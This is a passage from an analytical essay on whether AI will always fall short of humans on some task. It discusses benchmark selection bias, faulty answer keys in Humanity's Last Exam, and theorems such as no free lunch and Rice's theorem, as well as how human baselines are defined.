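where *x*ᵢⱼ is the score of model *j* on test *i*, *m*ᵢ is the average of all the models on that test, *g*ⱼ is the model's general ability, *λ*ᵢ is how strongly the test depends on general ability, and *e*ᵢⱼ is whatever remains. The "variance explained" is the share of the differences between models that the middle term accounts for.

The scores in Journal du Net hint at such a factor. Fable 5.2 led on five of the six tests that have scores for all four listed models, but the order of the other three varied by test. Claude Opus 5.5 was second in one coding test and in operating a computer, and last in scientific research and reading charts. Four models are far too few to estimate a factor, and these four are all close to the frontier. Adding small, old models to the sample would probably show a much stronger factor, because the large new models would beat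 them at almost everything. Any figure for variance explained therefore depends on which models were sampled as well as on AI's abilities.

In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson examine whether the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge in many fields, measure one ability or several. If they measure several, the overall score combines them, and two models with the same total could have quite different weaknesses.

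The workplace study described earlier provides better evidence for a shared dimension. It found that AI systems' profiles differ in overall level but have broadly the same shape, which is what a strong general factor would produce. It also shows that such a factor can coexist with an uneven profile, since planning and keeping track of hidden objects were among the weakest abilities of both the better and the worse systems.

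A single factor can explain all the differences between models without measuring how far they are from human performance. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 in mathematics and 10, 15 and 20 in vision, on scales with no upper limit. One factor explains all the differences between them, but if the human level in vision is 50, all three are far below it. If the pattern continued, vision would reach the human level when mathematics reached 140.

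If every model scores zero on a test, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did on memory storage, there are no differences to explain, so the test can't count for or against a general factor. A factor can also explain most of the variance overall but none of it on a particular test. For example, a factor that explains 80% of the variance across ten tests could explain 89% on nine and none on the tenth.

Still, a strong general factor would be evidence against one version of premise 3, in which AI's strengths grow while its weak areas stay the same. If that version were true, models that are better at the strong tasks would be no better at the weak ones. If they are better at both, general progress improves the weak areas too. Even then, a weak area could level off later, and some untested ability may never have improved.

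### Tests made from failures

People who build AI tests usually look for questions that current models get wrong, because a test that every model passes can't tell them apart. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that models had scored above 90% on popular older tests, so the creators of Humanity's Last Exam tried each new question on leading models first. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), they rejected any question that an AI answered correctly. This explains why early scores were so low, including GPT-4o's 2.7%.

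Other tests use milder filters. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) includes only research-level mathematics questions that at most three of five models had solved. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, first uses filters to ensure that questions are clear and that people can answer them. Its last filter serves only to keep the test hard for current models.

Such tests will show gaps even if few remain. Suppose there are a million everyday tasks, and AI fails at 10,000 of them this year, 1,000 next year and 100 the year after. Someone who collects 100 failures each year will produce three tests in a row on which the latest AI scores zero. Anyone who saw only those scores would conclude that nothing had changed, although 99% of the original failures had disappeared. A steady supply of new tests like these therefore shows at most that AI has some gap at every date, whereas Premise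 3 requires a single gap that never closes.

*Humanity's First Exam* also filtered its questions, which makes its high scores more impressive and its remaining failures less surprising. Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared on social media, and kept a new question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This filter is fairly weak. If each model had a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, and the tries were independent, the question would pass the filter 88% of the time. Models can therefore score 96% to 98% even on questions selected for causing mistakes. Google is now asking the public for everyday questions that today's models get wrong, so future versions will have the same bias.

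#### Faulty questions that look like gaps

Building a test only from questions that an AI got wrong also raises the share of faulty questions, meaning those whose official answers are wrong. Suppose 200 of 10,000 candidate questions are faulty, and an AI answers 95% of the sound questions correctly but never gives the official answer to a faulty one. The test would then contain 490 sound questions and all 200 faulty ones, so the faulty share would rise from 2% to 29%. If the AI answered 99% of the sound questions correctly, only 98 of them would remain, and about two thirds of the test questions would be faulty.

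Reviewers have found many such errors in Humanity's Last Exam. The research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the exam's biology and chemistry answers were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading*. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible.

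A similar problem turned up in medical tests that had not been filtered this way for the study. In *From Small to Large* (2026), 47% of the questions were answered correctly by all twelve models, and 107 questions (3.5%) by none. One of these 107 refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain. In another, a typo garbles the correct option. On both questions the models agreed with one another but not with the answer key, which is a reason to suspect the questions, though no independent clinician has judged them.

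Faulty questions can make a model appear to have a permanent gap in ability. If 29% of the answer keys are wrong, even a model that answers every question correctly will score only 71%. On a graph, its scores would level off as if the ability had stopped short of the human level.

#### Following one test over time

Repeated results on the same test are more informative than first results on a series of new ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from 8.3% at launch to 48.4% by February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% in November, though part of that gain may come from the tools it could use. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, which, like Humanity's Last Exam, were made up of tasks AI couldn't do when the tests were released.

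However, a fixed test has the opposite bias because developers train models on similar problems, as Karpathy described. Keeping the questions private helps prevent models from memorizing answers but doesn't stop developers from training them on the same type of puzzle.

The effort needed to find failures can also indicate how common they are. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made about 70,000 attempts to produce its 2,500 questions. If test builders recorded how many sound questions they discarded because models solved them, readers could see whether gaps were becoming rarer, even while every published test remained hard. A random sample of tasks, chosen before anyone knew how AI or people would do on them, would be better still. Narayanan said a real test of Moravec's paradox would need such a sample.

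## Arguments that some gap must always remain

Some writers use theorems about learning and computation to argue that AGI is impossible or infeasible. To support premise 3, a proof must show that people can do at least one task at which every AI will always fall short of the human baseline. Proving that every AI must fail at something isn't enough, because people might fail at the same thing.

### No free lunch

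In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published a theorem about search, which means looking for the best of many options by testing them one at a time. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) states the theorem for methods that learn about the options only by testing them, never test the same option twice and make no random choices. The theorem also assumes that every possible assignment of values to the options counts equally. Under these conditions, any two methods do equally well on average, by any measure of success. This is called the "no free lunch" theorem because a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes the same result for supervised learning, in which a method learns from labeled examples.

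For example, three items, A, B and C, each labeled yes or no, have eight possible labelings. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. One rule predicts that C has the same label as B, and another predicts that it has the opposite label.

| A | B | C | "Same as B" | "Reverse of B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Right | Wrong |
| No | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
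| No | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| No | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | No | No | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |

Both rules predict C correctly in four of the eight labelings, and so does any other rule. Whatever labels the learner sees for A and B, exactly two labelings fit them, one where C is a yes and one where it is a no, so any prediction is right in one and wrong in the other.

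Now suppose the items are in order of size, and the label is yes for everything above some unknown cutoff. Only four labelings are possible: no-no-no, no-no-yes, no-yes-yes and yes-yes-yes. "Same as B" is right for three of them and "reverse of B" for only one. The rules still tie over all eight labelings, but the other four never occur.

The same thing happens in a search for an item labeled yes. Over all eight labelings, each item is a yes four times, so it doesn't matter where the search begins. Over the four that can occur, C is a yes three times and A only once, so the search should start with C. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, shows that when all the problems in a finite set are equally likely, search methods tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the values among the items always produces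 another problem in the set. The four labelings don't satisfy this condition, because shuffling no-no-yes can produce no-yes-no, which isn't one of the four. Igel and Toussaint report that the kinds of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy it.

Human tasks are a tiny fraction of all possible problems. If ten yes-or-no features describe each item, there are 1,024 possible items and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to label them, a number with 309 digits. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹ computer programs are at most 100 bits long, and each can produce only one labeling, so together they produce less than one in 10²⁷⁷ of the labelings. Most of the rest are noise, with no pattern for anyone to learn.

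Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real-world problems disproportionately produce data that a short program could describe, and that neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, are also biased toward simplicity. In their experiments, networks designed for one field, such as computer vision, could compress data from seemingly unrelated fields. Language models were more likely to generate simple sequences, even with random weights. If real tasks share this much structure, one learner could be good at many of them without contradicting the no free lunch theorem.

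Wolpert uses an even spread over all possible problems as a tool for proving other results, and doesn't assume that real problems are spread that way. If they were, the consequences would be absurd. Researchers commonly choose between methods by picking the one that does best on held-back data. Wolpert points out that, across all possible problems, picking the one that does worst would work better just as often as picking the best. Human learning has no advantage across all possible problems either, so the theorem can't show that AI must fall behind people on the problems people actually solve.

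### Finite resources and specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorem to argue that AI should specialize. Yann LeCun, the critic of language models mentioned earlier, is one of the four authors. They reject any definition of AGI that covers every computable task, because no single method works best on every problem. They also argue that a system that concentrates finite energy on a finite set of tasks can reasonably be expected to outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many. If a system divides energy *E* evenly among *n* tasks, each gets *E*/*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows.

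This argument counts against a machine that can do literally anything. Coverage requires much less, because the domain of human intelligence is finite, as Goldfeder and colleagues accept. Suppose there are 1,000 human tasks, reaching the human level takes one unit of effort on each, and a developer has 10,000 units. An even split gives each task ten units, so the generalist passes the human level on every task. A specialist that gets all 10,000 units will probably be far better at its one task, but the generalist still has coverage. This example also assumes that effort on one task never helps with another, and Goldblum and colleagues found the opposite.

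Goldfeder and colleagues give evidence that specialists have an advantage. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, made dramatic gains because its designers focused on that one problem. Training a model on several tasks can also cause "negative transfer", in which the tasks compete for the model's capacity and performance on some of them drops. They conclude that an AI asked to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry is very unlikely to beat a specialized AI at either task. But a generalist could lose to both specialized AIs and still do both tasks better than any person.

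They also accept that a generalist could keep up by specializing internally. Some large models already do this by sending different queries to different parts of the network. For the purpose of coverage, such a model counts as one system that does many things.

The paper by Goldfeder and colleagues is awkward support for premise 3 because of the goal they propose in place of AGI. "Superhuman adaptable intelligence" is AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks humans can't do. If such a system is feasible, no human task is permanently out of AI's reach. The system might be unable to hold every skill at once, but its owner could train a separate copy for each task, and together the copies would cover every task humans can do.

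### The theorem that learning human behavior is infeasible

The no-free-lunch and energy arguments both concern sets of tasks much larger than the set of tasks humans perform. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) addresses human behavior directly. It describes a hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it.

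The theorem's assumptions are generous to the engineer:

- Human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists.
- The data have no errors or bias, and the engineer can collect more at will.
- The engineer may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- The finished program can have at most *K* bits, where *K* stands for the available memory.
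- The program has to be only slightly more human-like than random guessing, and the method has to produce such a program only some of the time.

In symbols, the engineer is looking for a program *A* such that

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation that takes up to *n* bits to describe, *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviors a person might show in that situation. If ten of 1,000 possible behaviors are human-like, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, so the program has to succeed slightly more often than that. The margin *ε*(*n*) can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*.

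Even so, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the task is intractable, meaning that the resources it needs grow explosively as the situations become more complex. For example, if the work doubled with every extra bit, 10 bits would take about a thousand steps and 100 bits about 10³⁰. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need some 40,000 years for the 100-bit case.

The proof works by contradiction. It uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which the input is a set of bit strings, each with a yes-or-no answer. Either a short, efficient program is guaranteed to predict every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the problem is to determine which case holds. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable, under the usual assumption that the hardest problems in a standard class have no fast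 solution.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it the strings as "situations" and the answers as "behaviors", then test the program it produced on fresh examples. If the best program after enough repetitions beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and otherwise none does. This would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. Since there isn't one, Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist either.

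Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in an enormous number of situations, however impressive it looks. They argue the same about separate abilities such as language and perception. If engineers could build these abilities one at a time and easily combine them, they would have a fast way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out. The same reasoning would apply to a patchwork of specialized systems.

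#### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the theorem is supposed to be about examples of human behavior, but the proof uses strings in Perfect-vs-Chance that can come from any source a computer can sample quickly. A method could learn well from human examples and fail completely on those strings. The proof therefore rules out only a method that learns from every such source, a much stronger requirement than learning from people.

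Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behavior with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would also apply to telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is trivial.

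As with the two claims about permanent gaps, the mistake is to confuse "every" with "some". According to the proof, for every fast learning method, there is some source of data that defeats it, but van Rooij and colleagues need one particular source, human behavior, to defeat every fast method. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some simple functions are too hard to learn from examples. But human behavior is far from arbitrary. For example, a record of people playing chess contains almost no illegal moves, and photographs of natural scenes have a regular structure.

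According to Guerzhoy, a repaired proof would have to define human-like behavior mathematically, which nobody has done. It would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others. Networks designed for images learn easily from photographs because their inductive bias suits photographs, and some other design might suit human behavior. Guerzhoy concedes that nobody knows of such a design and perhaps nobody ever will, but there is no proof that it can't exist.

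Another possible repair is to find some human behavior that is provably unlearnable. People can encrypt messages, for example, and no learner could predict the encrypted text without the secret key. But another person couldn't either, so this failure is not interesting. People have limited working memory, so they usually carry out complicated procedures on paper or with a computer. If the training data include the intermediate steps or the computer code, the procedure may be easy to learn.

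Even with a sound proof, the theorem would fit premise 3 imperfectly, because it is about behaving as people do. An AI that never made arithmetic mistakes would be less human-like but better at arithmetic, so failing to behave like a person is closer to failing an exact match than to failing coverage. The difference is smaller for tasks that people usually get right, because behaving like a person on those tasks largely means doing them well.

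Van Rooij and colleagues make a stronger case against calling AGI inevitable. Anyone who claims that the search for AGI is bound to succeed needs a method that will find it in a realistic time, and nobody has proved that they have one. Guerzhoy agrees that AGI hasn't been proved inevitable, and says that the criticism of the theorem doesn't show that AGI is feasible.

### Undecidability

Other attempted proofs rely on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. The theorem applies to any property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack. It states that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has such a property, which makes the property "undecidable".

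An argument that circulates online as the "Infinite Choice Barrier" uses Rice's theorem to conclude that AGI is impossible. It assumes that a general intelligence has to choose well over a range of problems too large for any procedure to list. By the theorem, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program chooses nearly optimally on every problem. The argument concludes that no program does, and that every program must go badly wrong somewhere.

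This last step is a mistake. Rice's theorem limits what a general method for checking programs could find out, but it doesn't limit how good a program can be. For example, no method can decide for every program whether it prints 0 whatever the input, because a long and complicated program might print 0 a trillion times and then print 1. Yet a program consisting of the single instruction to print 0 plainly has this property.

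The conclusion would also be too weak to support premise 3. A program that does badly on some problem may still do better on it than any person. Even on this argument, people sometimes decide such questions wrongly, so supporting the premise would take a further reason to think that people do better on them than machines.

A related claim is that a system working with a finite set of symbols can never invent a new concept, so an AI trained on Newton's physics could never arrive at relativity. But physicists write about relativity in ordinary letters and mathematical symbols. A finite alphabet allows infinitely many sentences, including ones that define new ideas.

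#### Certifying AGI and building it

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses Rice's theorem more carefully. Majumdar defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time and other resources. To qualify, a system must meet nine conditions, including success on most tasks, quick learning, benefit from earlier experience, and accurate confidence in its own answers.

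The theorem about certification also assumes that at least one system meets the definition and at least one doesn't. Majumdar concludes from this that no computable procedure can correctly determine for every system, given its description, whether it is an AGI. An AI therefore can't do this for itself and its successors either.

This theorem is about whether anyone could recognize every AGI from its description. It can't show that AGI is impossible, because it assumes that an AGI is possible. If no system could meet the definition, certification would be easy, since an inspector who always answered "no" would never be wrong.

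Rice's theorem rules out only an inspector that answers correctly about every system. An inspector could still be right about many systems and answer "don't know" about the rest. The theorem also concerns programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's systems have time limits. If the list of tasks is finite and each has a time limit, an inspector can run a system on all of them, provided the system's behavior doesn't involve chance. Majumdar says that plans for AI to improve itself are ill-posed if they require it to certify its own generality. But AI systems and their developers can improve a model by testing it on many tasks, without certifying its generality.

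Under another of Majumdar's theorems, a system that fails at even one task loses its status as an AGI if that task becomes common enough. For example, a system allowed to fail 5% of the time loses that status if a task it can't do comes to make up 10% of its work. Majumdar describes the necessary change in task frequency as arbitrarily small, but the proof requires it to be larger than the permitted failure rate.

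This theorem assumes a gap, so it can't show that there has to be one. For a finite list of tasks, Majumdar also proves that a system's average performance under the least favorable mix of tasks equals its performance on its worst task. Majumdar takes this to rule out any AGI whose status doesn't depend on the mix. But by the same equation, a system passes under every mix if its performance on its worst task is above the required level. When performance is measured against the human baseline, that requirement is the coverage condition.

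### The human brain as an existence proof

The main reply to all these arguments is that human brains are physical systems, and they have the human profile of abilities. If an argument's premises are as true of brains as of computers, its conclusion should hold for brains too. Such an argument would imply that people can't do things they already do, so something in it must be wrong.

The no free lunch theorems don't rule out AGI, because they apply to human brains too. A brain does no better than any other learner when averaged over all possible problems, yet people still learn to speak and do physics. Limited resources don't rule out AGI either, since brains divide a finite supply of energy among many abilities. Undecidability doesn't rule it out, since people had general abilities long before anyone could have certified them.

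The reply is less decisive against van Rooij and colleagues. They grant that a program with human abilities exists and deny only that an engineer could find it by training a machine on examples. Evolution produced human brains without human examples to copy, so its success doesn't contradict their claim. Children are a better comparison because they pick up human behavior from limited experience in a few years, but they begin with brains that evolution has shaped. Their example shows that the right inductive bias makes the learning feasible, as Guerzhoy suggests it might, but not how to give a machine that bias.

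As a test of other arguments, the reply needs no theory of how brains work. It takes more to turn it into a proof that a computer can have every human ability. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, lay out such a proof in order to reject it:

1. The human brain is a physical system of finite size.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes over time.
3. A universal quantum computer can simulate any such system as precisely as one likes.

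The third step comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who proposed in 1985 that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Deutsch specified a quantum computer because an ordinary one can't perfectly simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended. The principle is widely accepted but unproved. Someone who rejects it can accept that brains are physical and still doubt that a computer could reproduce what brains do.

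The proof also doesn't establish how much computing power a simulation would need. Nobody knows how much detail would be enough. A simulation that followed every particle might need far more computing power than anyone will ever have, while a coarser one might leave out something important.

The existence of brains also does not show that present methods will lead to AGI, and neither does the universal approximation theorem, which defenders of neural networks sometimes cite. Under this theorem, a large enough network can imitate any continuous function, on a bounded range of inputs, as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this establishes only that a suitable network exists. Training might never find it, and the theorem assumes a fixed function, whereas the situations people deal with keep changing. Van Rooij and colleagues likewise distinguish between a program that exists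 and one that someone can find. The critics are right that the existence of a suitable network does not show that training will find it.

### Whether anyone could model a brain

Some people avoid the existence proof by saying the mind isn't physical. Landgrebe and Smith have a better objection because they are strict materialists. They argue that AGI is impossible because nobody can ever obtain the mathematical models it would require.

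A computer runs algorithms, and in their view an algorithm implements a mathematical model. Simulating a brain would therefore require its exact starting state and equations for how it changes. They estimate that this means specifying roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They argue that nobody can get all this information, but they don't say the result would be impossible to compute if someone had it.

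They argue that learning from data can't fill the gap, because human life is non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, watching one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases. Their example of a non-ergodic process, taken from physicist Ole Peters, is a bet that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of many players grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while a player with equal wins and losses has 52 cents.

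Machine learning relies on new data coming from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings change in ways that always break this condition. If so, a model's low error on past data does not guarantee low error on future data.

But a system with no guarantee of success might still succeed. A person who moves to a new country or starts a new job has no guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. So by their own account, a physical system can cope with a changing world. To show that a computer can't, they must rely on their claim that nobody can model the brain.

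This claim is hard to refute directly, but it would support a permanent gap only if AI had to work by copying a brain. Coverage requires a machine to perform as well as people, by whatever means. The systems that reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics Olympiad did so without a model of a mathematician's brain. Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behavior needs the whole system, because illness or intoxicating drugs can disrupt thought by disturbing just part of the brain. That is evidence about how brains work, but a machine with a different design might not depend on the same parts.

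A builder also seems to need only a brain state that works, not an exact record of one particular brain. Every person's brain is in a different state, and that state changes from moment to moment without the person losing the ability to read or cook. Landgrebe and Smith add that an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and so couldn't predict an open environment. But a person also lives through only one course of events and can't predict an open environment. To match a person, a simulation would only need to react to new situations as that person would.

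Landgrebe and Smith also discuss AI tests, citing an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 programming problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They acknowledge that bad tests don't show AGI to be impossible. Some of the flaws made the model look worse than it was, because the tests rejected working solutions.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines can't cope with material absent from their training data, which researchers can test by continually writing new questions and withholding them from training. AI's rapid gains on the private puzzles and unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI count against this prediction. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that puzzles and games have fixed rules, and that developers had trained their models on similar ones. A test closer to their argument would put an AI and a new employee in the same workplace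 for several months while the people, rules and goals around them changed.

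## Whether human ability is a full circle

Premise 4 of the argument treats the human domain as a fixed, full region, which Pueyo and Fraser both drew as a circle. In his last drawing, Fraser replaced the circle with a second star for human ability. Romero defends this version in The Algorithmic Bridge by listing what people are good and bad at. People read faces easily, handle objects in space and understand what causes what, but they are slow at arithmetic, are bad at probability and can hold very little in working memory. Like Moravec and Karpathy, Romero attributes the strengths to evolution.

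### Why every species looks round to itself

Romero borrows an idea from the zoologist Jakob von Uexküll, who in the early 20th century used the word *Umwelt* for the world as an animal's own senses and needs define it. A tick's world consists of the smell of butyric acid, the warmth of mammals' blood and the feel of hair. A bat's world centers on echolocation and flight. By a bat's standards people are incompetent, because they walk into walls in the dark. Romero concludes that every creature's abilities look like a circle from its own point of view and like an odd star from any other.

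Human ability looks like a full circle partly because it is used as the unit of measurement. Suppose an outside observer gives a person 10 points for recognizing faces and 1 for finding the way in the dark, and gives a bat the reverse. Dividing each score by the person's score on the same task gives the person 1 and 1, and the bat 0.1 and 10. Dividing by the bat's scores instead gives the bat 1 and 1, and the person 10 and 0.1. Whichever species supplies the unit scores 1 on every task, so its abilities form a circle when plotted.

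The choice of tasks has a similar effect. A list of things people can do would leave out echolocation, so the bat's greatest strength wouldn't appear in the drawing. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, as saying that intelligence tests contain only tasks people can do, because including a task nobody can do would be pointless.

Researchers who measure AI's unevenness deliberately treat human ability as a full circle. Morris and colleagues call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the same pattern as the human baseline, and jagged to the extent that they don't. Their scale sets average human performance at zero on every task. They use groups of people as the baseline because an individual can also be jagged. Someone two standard deviations above average in mathematics and one below on visual puzzles would be about as jagged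 as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Using human ability as the reference helps predict where an AI will surprise its users. But human ability looks like a full circle because it is the reference, so the shape isn't evidence that human intelligence is complete in a way that AI isn't.

### Which people set the baseline

The size and shape of the region also depend on whose abilities count. Suppose humanity consisted of three people and there were only four tasks.

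| Score out of 10 | Mathematics | Diagnosis | Cooking | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, a mathematician | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben, a doctor | 4 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Chloe, a cook | 2 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Average of the three | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Best person at each task | 9 | 9 | 10 | 6 |

An AI that scores 6 on every task covers the average adult but not Ana, who is better at mathematics. An AI with exactly Ana's scores doesn't cover the average adult, because she scores below average on other tasks. Replacing the average adult with one expert therefore extends the region in one direction and shrinks it in others.

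Matching the best person at each task is a much higher standard, and matching the three people working together is at least as high, since they can give each task to whoever does it best. Together they can also do things that none of them could do alone, such as running a hospital kitchen that adapts each meal to the patient's illness, which would take both Ben and Chloe.

Ana, Ben and Chloe each fall short of the row for the best person at each task on at least two of the four tasks. Real people fall short too, since nobody is the world's best mathematician, doctor, cook and driver all at once. No human would pass a test of general intelligence that used either of these two baselines.

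None of the three covers the average either. They are an extreme group, but the problem also arises in a realistic population. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, on ten mental faculties such as perception, memory and social cognition. The possible results it describes include scoring above the human median on all ten faculties and scoring at the 99th percentile on all ten.

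If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. They are probably related, since the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Suppose each pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly related, and the scores follow bell curves. Then one person in eleven is above the median on all ten, and about one in 100,000 reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. Most people would therefore fail a test that required even median performance on every faculty.

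Burnell and colleagues also consider requiring an AI to match the best score in the sample on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. The maximum also depends on how many people take the test. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 people will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. So a region defined by the best person at each task grows as researchers test more people.

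The ARC-AGI-3 games already use a composite baseline. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the benchmark, ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the designers rank the people who finished it by how few actions they used, and the baseline is the action count of someone near the middle, such as the third of five. The baselines for different levels can therefore come from different people. If only five of the ten finish a level, the person in third place did better than seven of the ten, so the standard is stricter than "median" suggests.

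#### How narrow experts are

Real experts may be almost as lopsided as Ana, Ben and Chloe. In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) collects studies in which expertise failed to carry over to nearby tasks. Surgeons' years of practice didn't predict how well they did on a keyhole surgery simulator. Neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart cases. Radiologists, who search images for a living, were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Experts can be worse than beginners when the rules change, as accountants were when a new tax law replaced one they knew well.

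These findings are compatible with Spearman's, because people who do well on one test may tend to do well on others even though years of training in one skill add little to the rest. Kilov concludes that if narrow, brittle expertise counts as intelligence in people, a machine made of millions of specialized modules could count as generally intelligent too. However, most of this evidence is about top professionals, and a neurologist who struggles with heart cases can still cook, drive and follow a film.

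In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He uses the typical person as the baseline because many people would fail some requirements of a much higher bar, even though we think of people as having general intelligence. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole range of human thought, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies.

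The choice of standard changes the forecast for AGI by years. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their baseline, which falls somewhere between the two.

### The dispute over human generality

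Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, go further and deny that people are general at all. They distinguish two reasons for thinking that people are general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, walking and abstract thinking. The other is that people can specialize in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. The researchers consider both reasons circular, because anyone who gives them defines generality by what people do and then concludes that people have it.

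Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human player ever, yet it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. In the podcast interview covered in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun explains that people don't have enough memory to search through the many possible sequences of moves. On this view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

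LeCun has also described a task he thinks no human could learn, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes. About a million nerve fibers connect each eye to the brain. Suppose a device shuffled them at random, so that every point in the image still reached the brain but in the wrong place. LeCun argues that even someone who had the device from infancy would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex relies on neighboring fibers carrying neighboring parts of the image. The number of ways to order a million fibers has more than five million digits, and ordinary vision works with very few of them. This is a thought experiment, so nobody knows how well the brain would adapt.

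#### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, reaches the same conclusion by defining an agent as general if it can learn anything any other agent can learn. Computer programs can guess what a face looks like from a recording of the voice, recover a password from the sound of typing, and estimate from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes. If no unaided human could learn to do these things, humans are not general by this definition. They also lack some abilities that other animals have.

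This definition is extremely demanding. If two agents could each learn everything except one trick that only the other could learn, neither would be general. Yampolskiy accepts that AGI in this sense is far beyond human level and treats it as equivalent to superintelligence. In his terms, what most people call AGI would be only "human-level AI". His argument therefore separates two goals that others treat as one, but it does not show that either is impossible.

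#### Hassabis's reply

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered LeCun on X in December 2025. According to The Decoder, he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent. But he argued that brains are general in the sense of a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation, and so could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people invented chess, as well as science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

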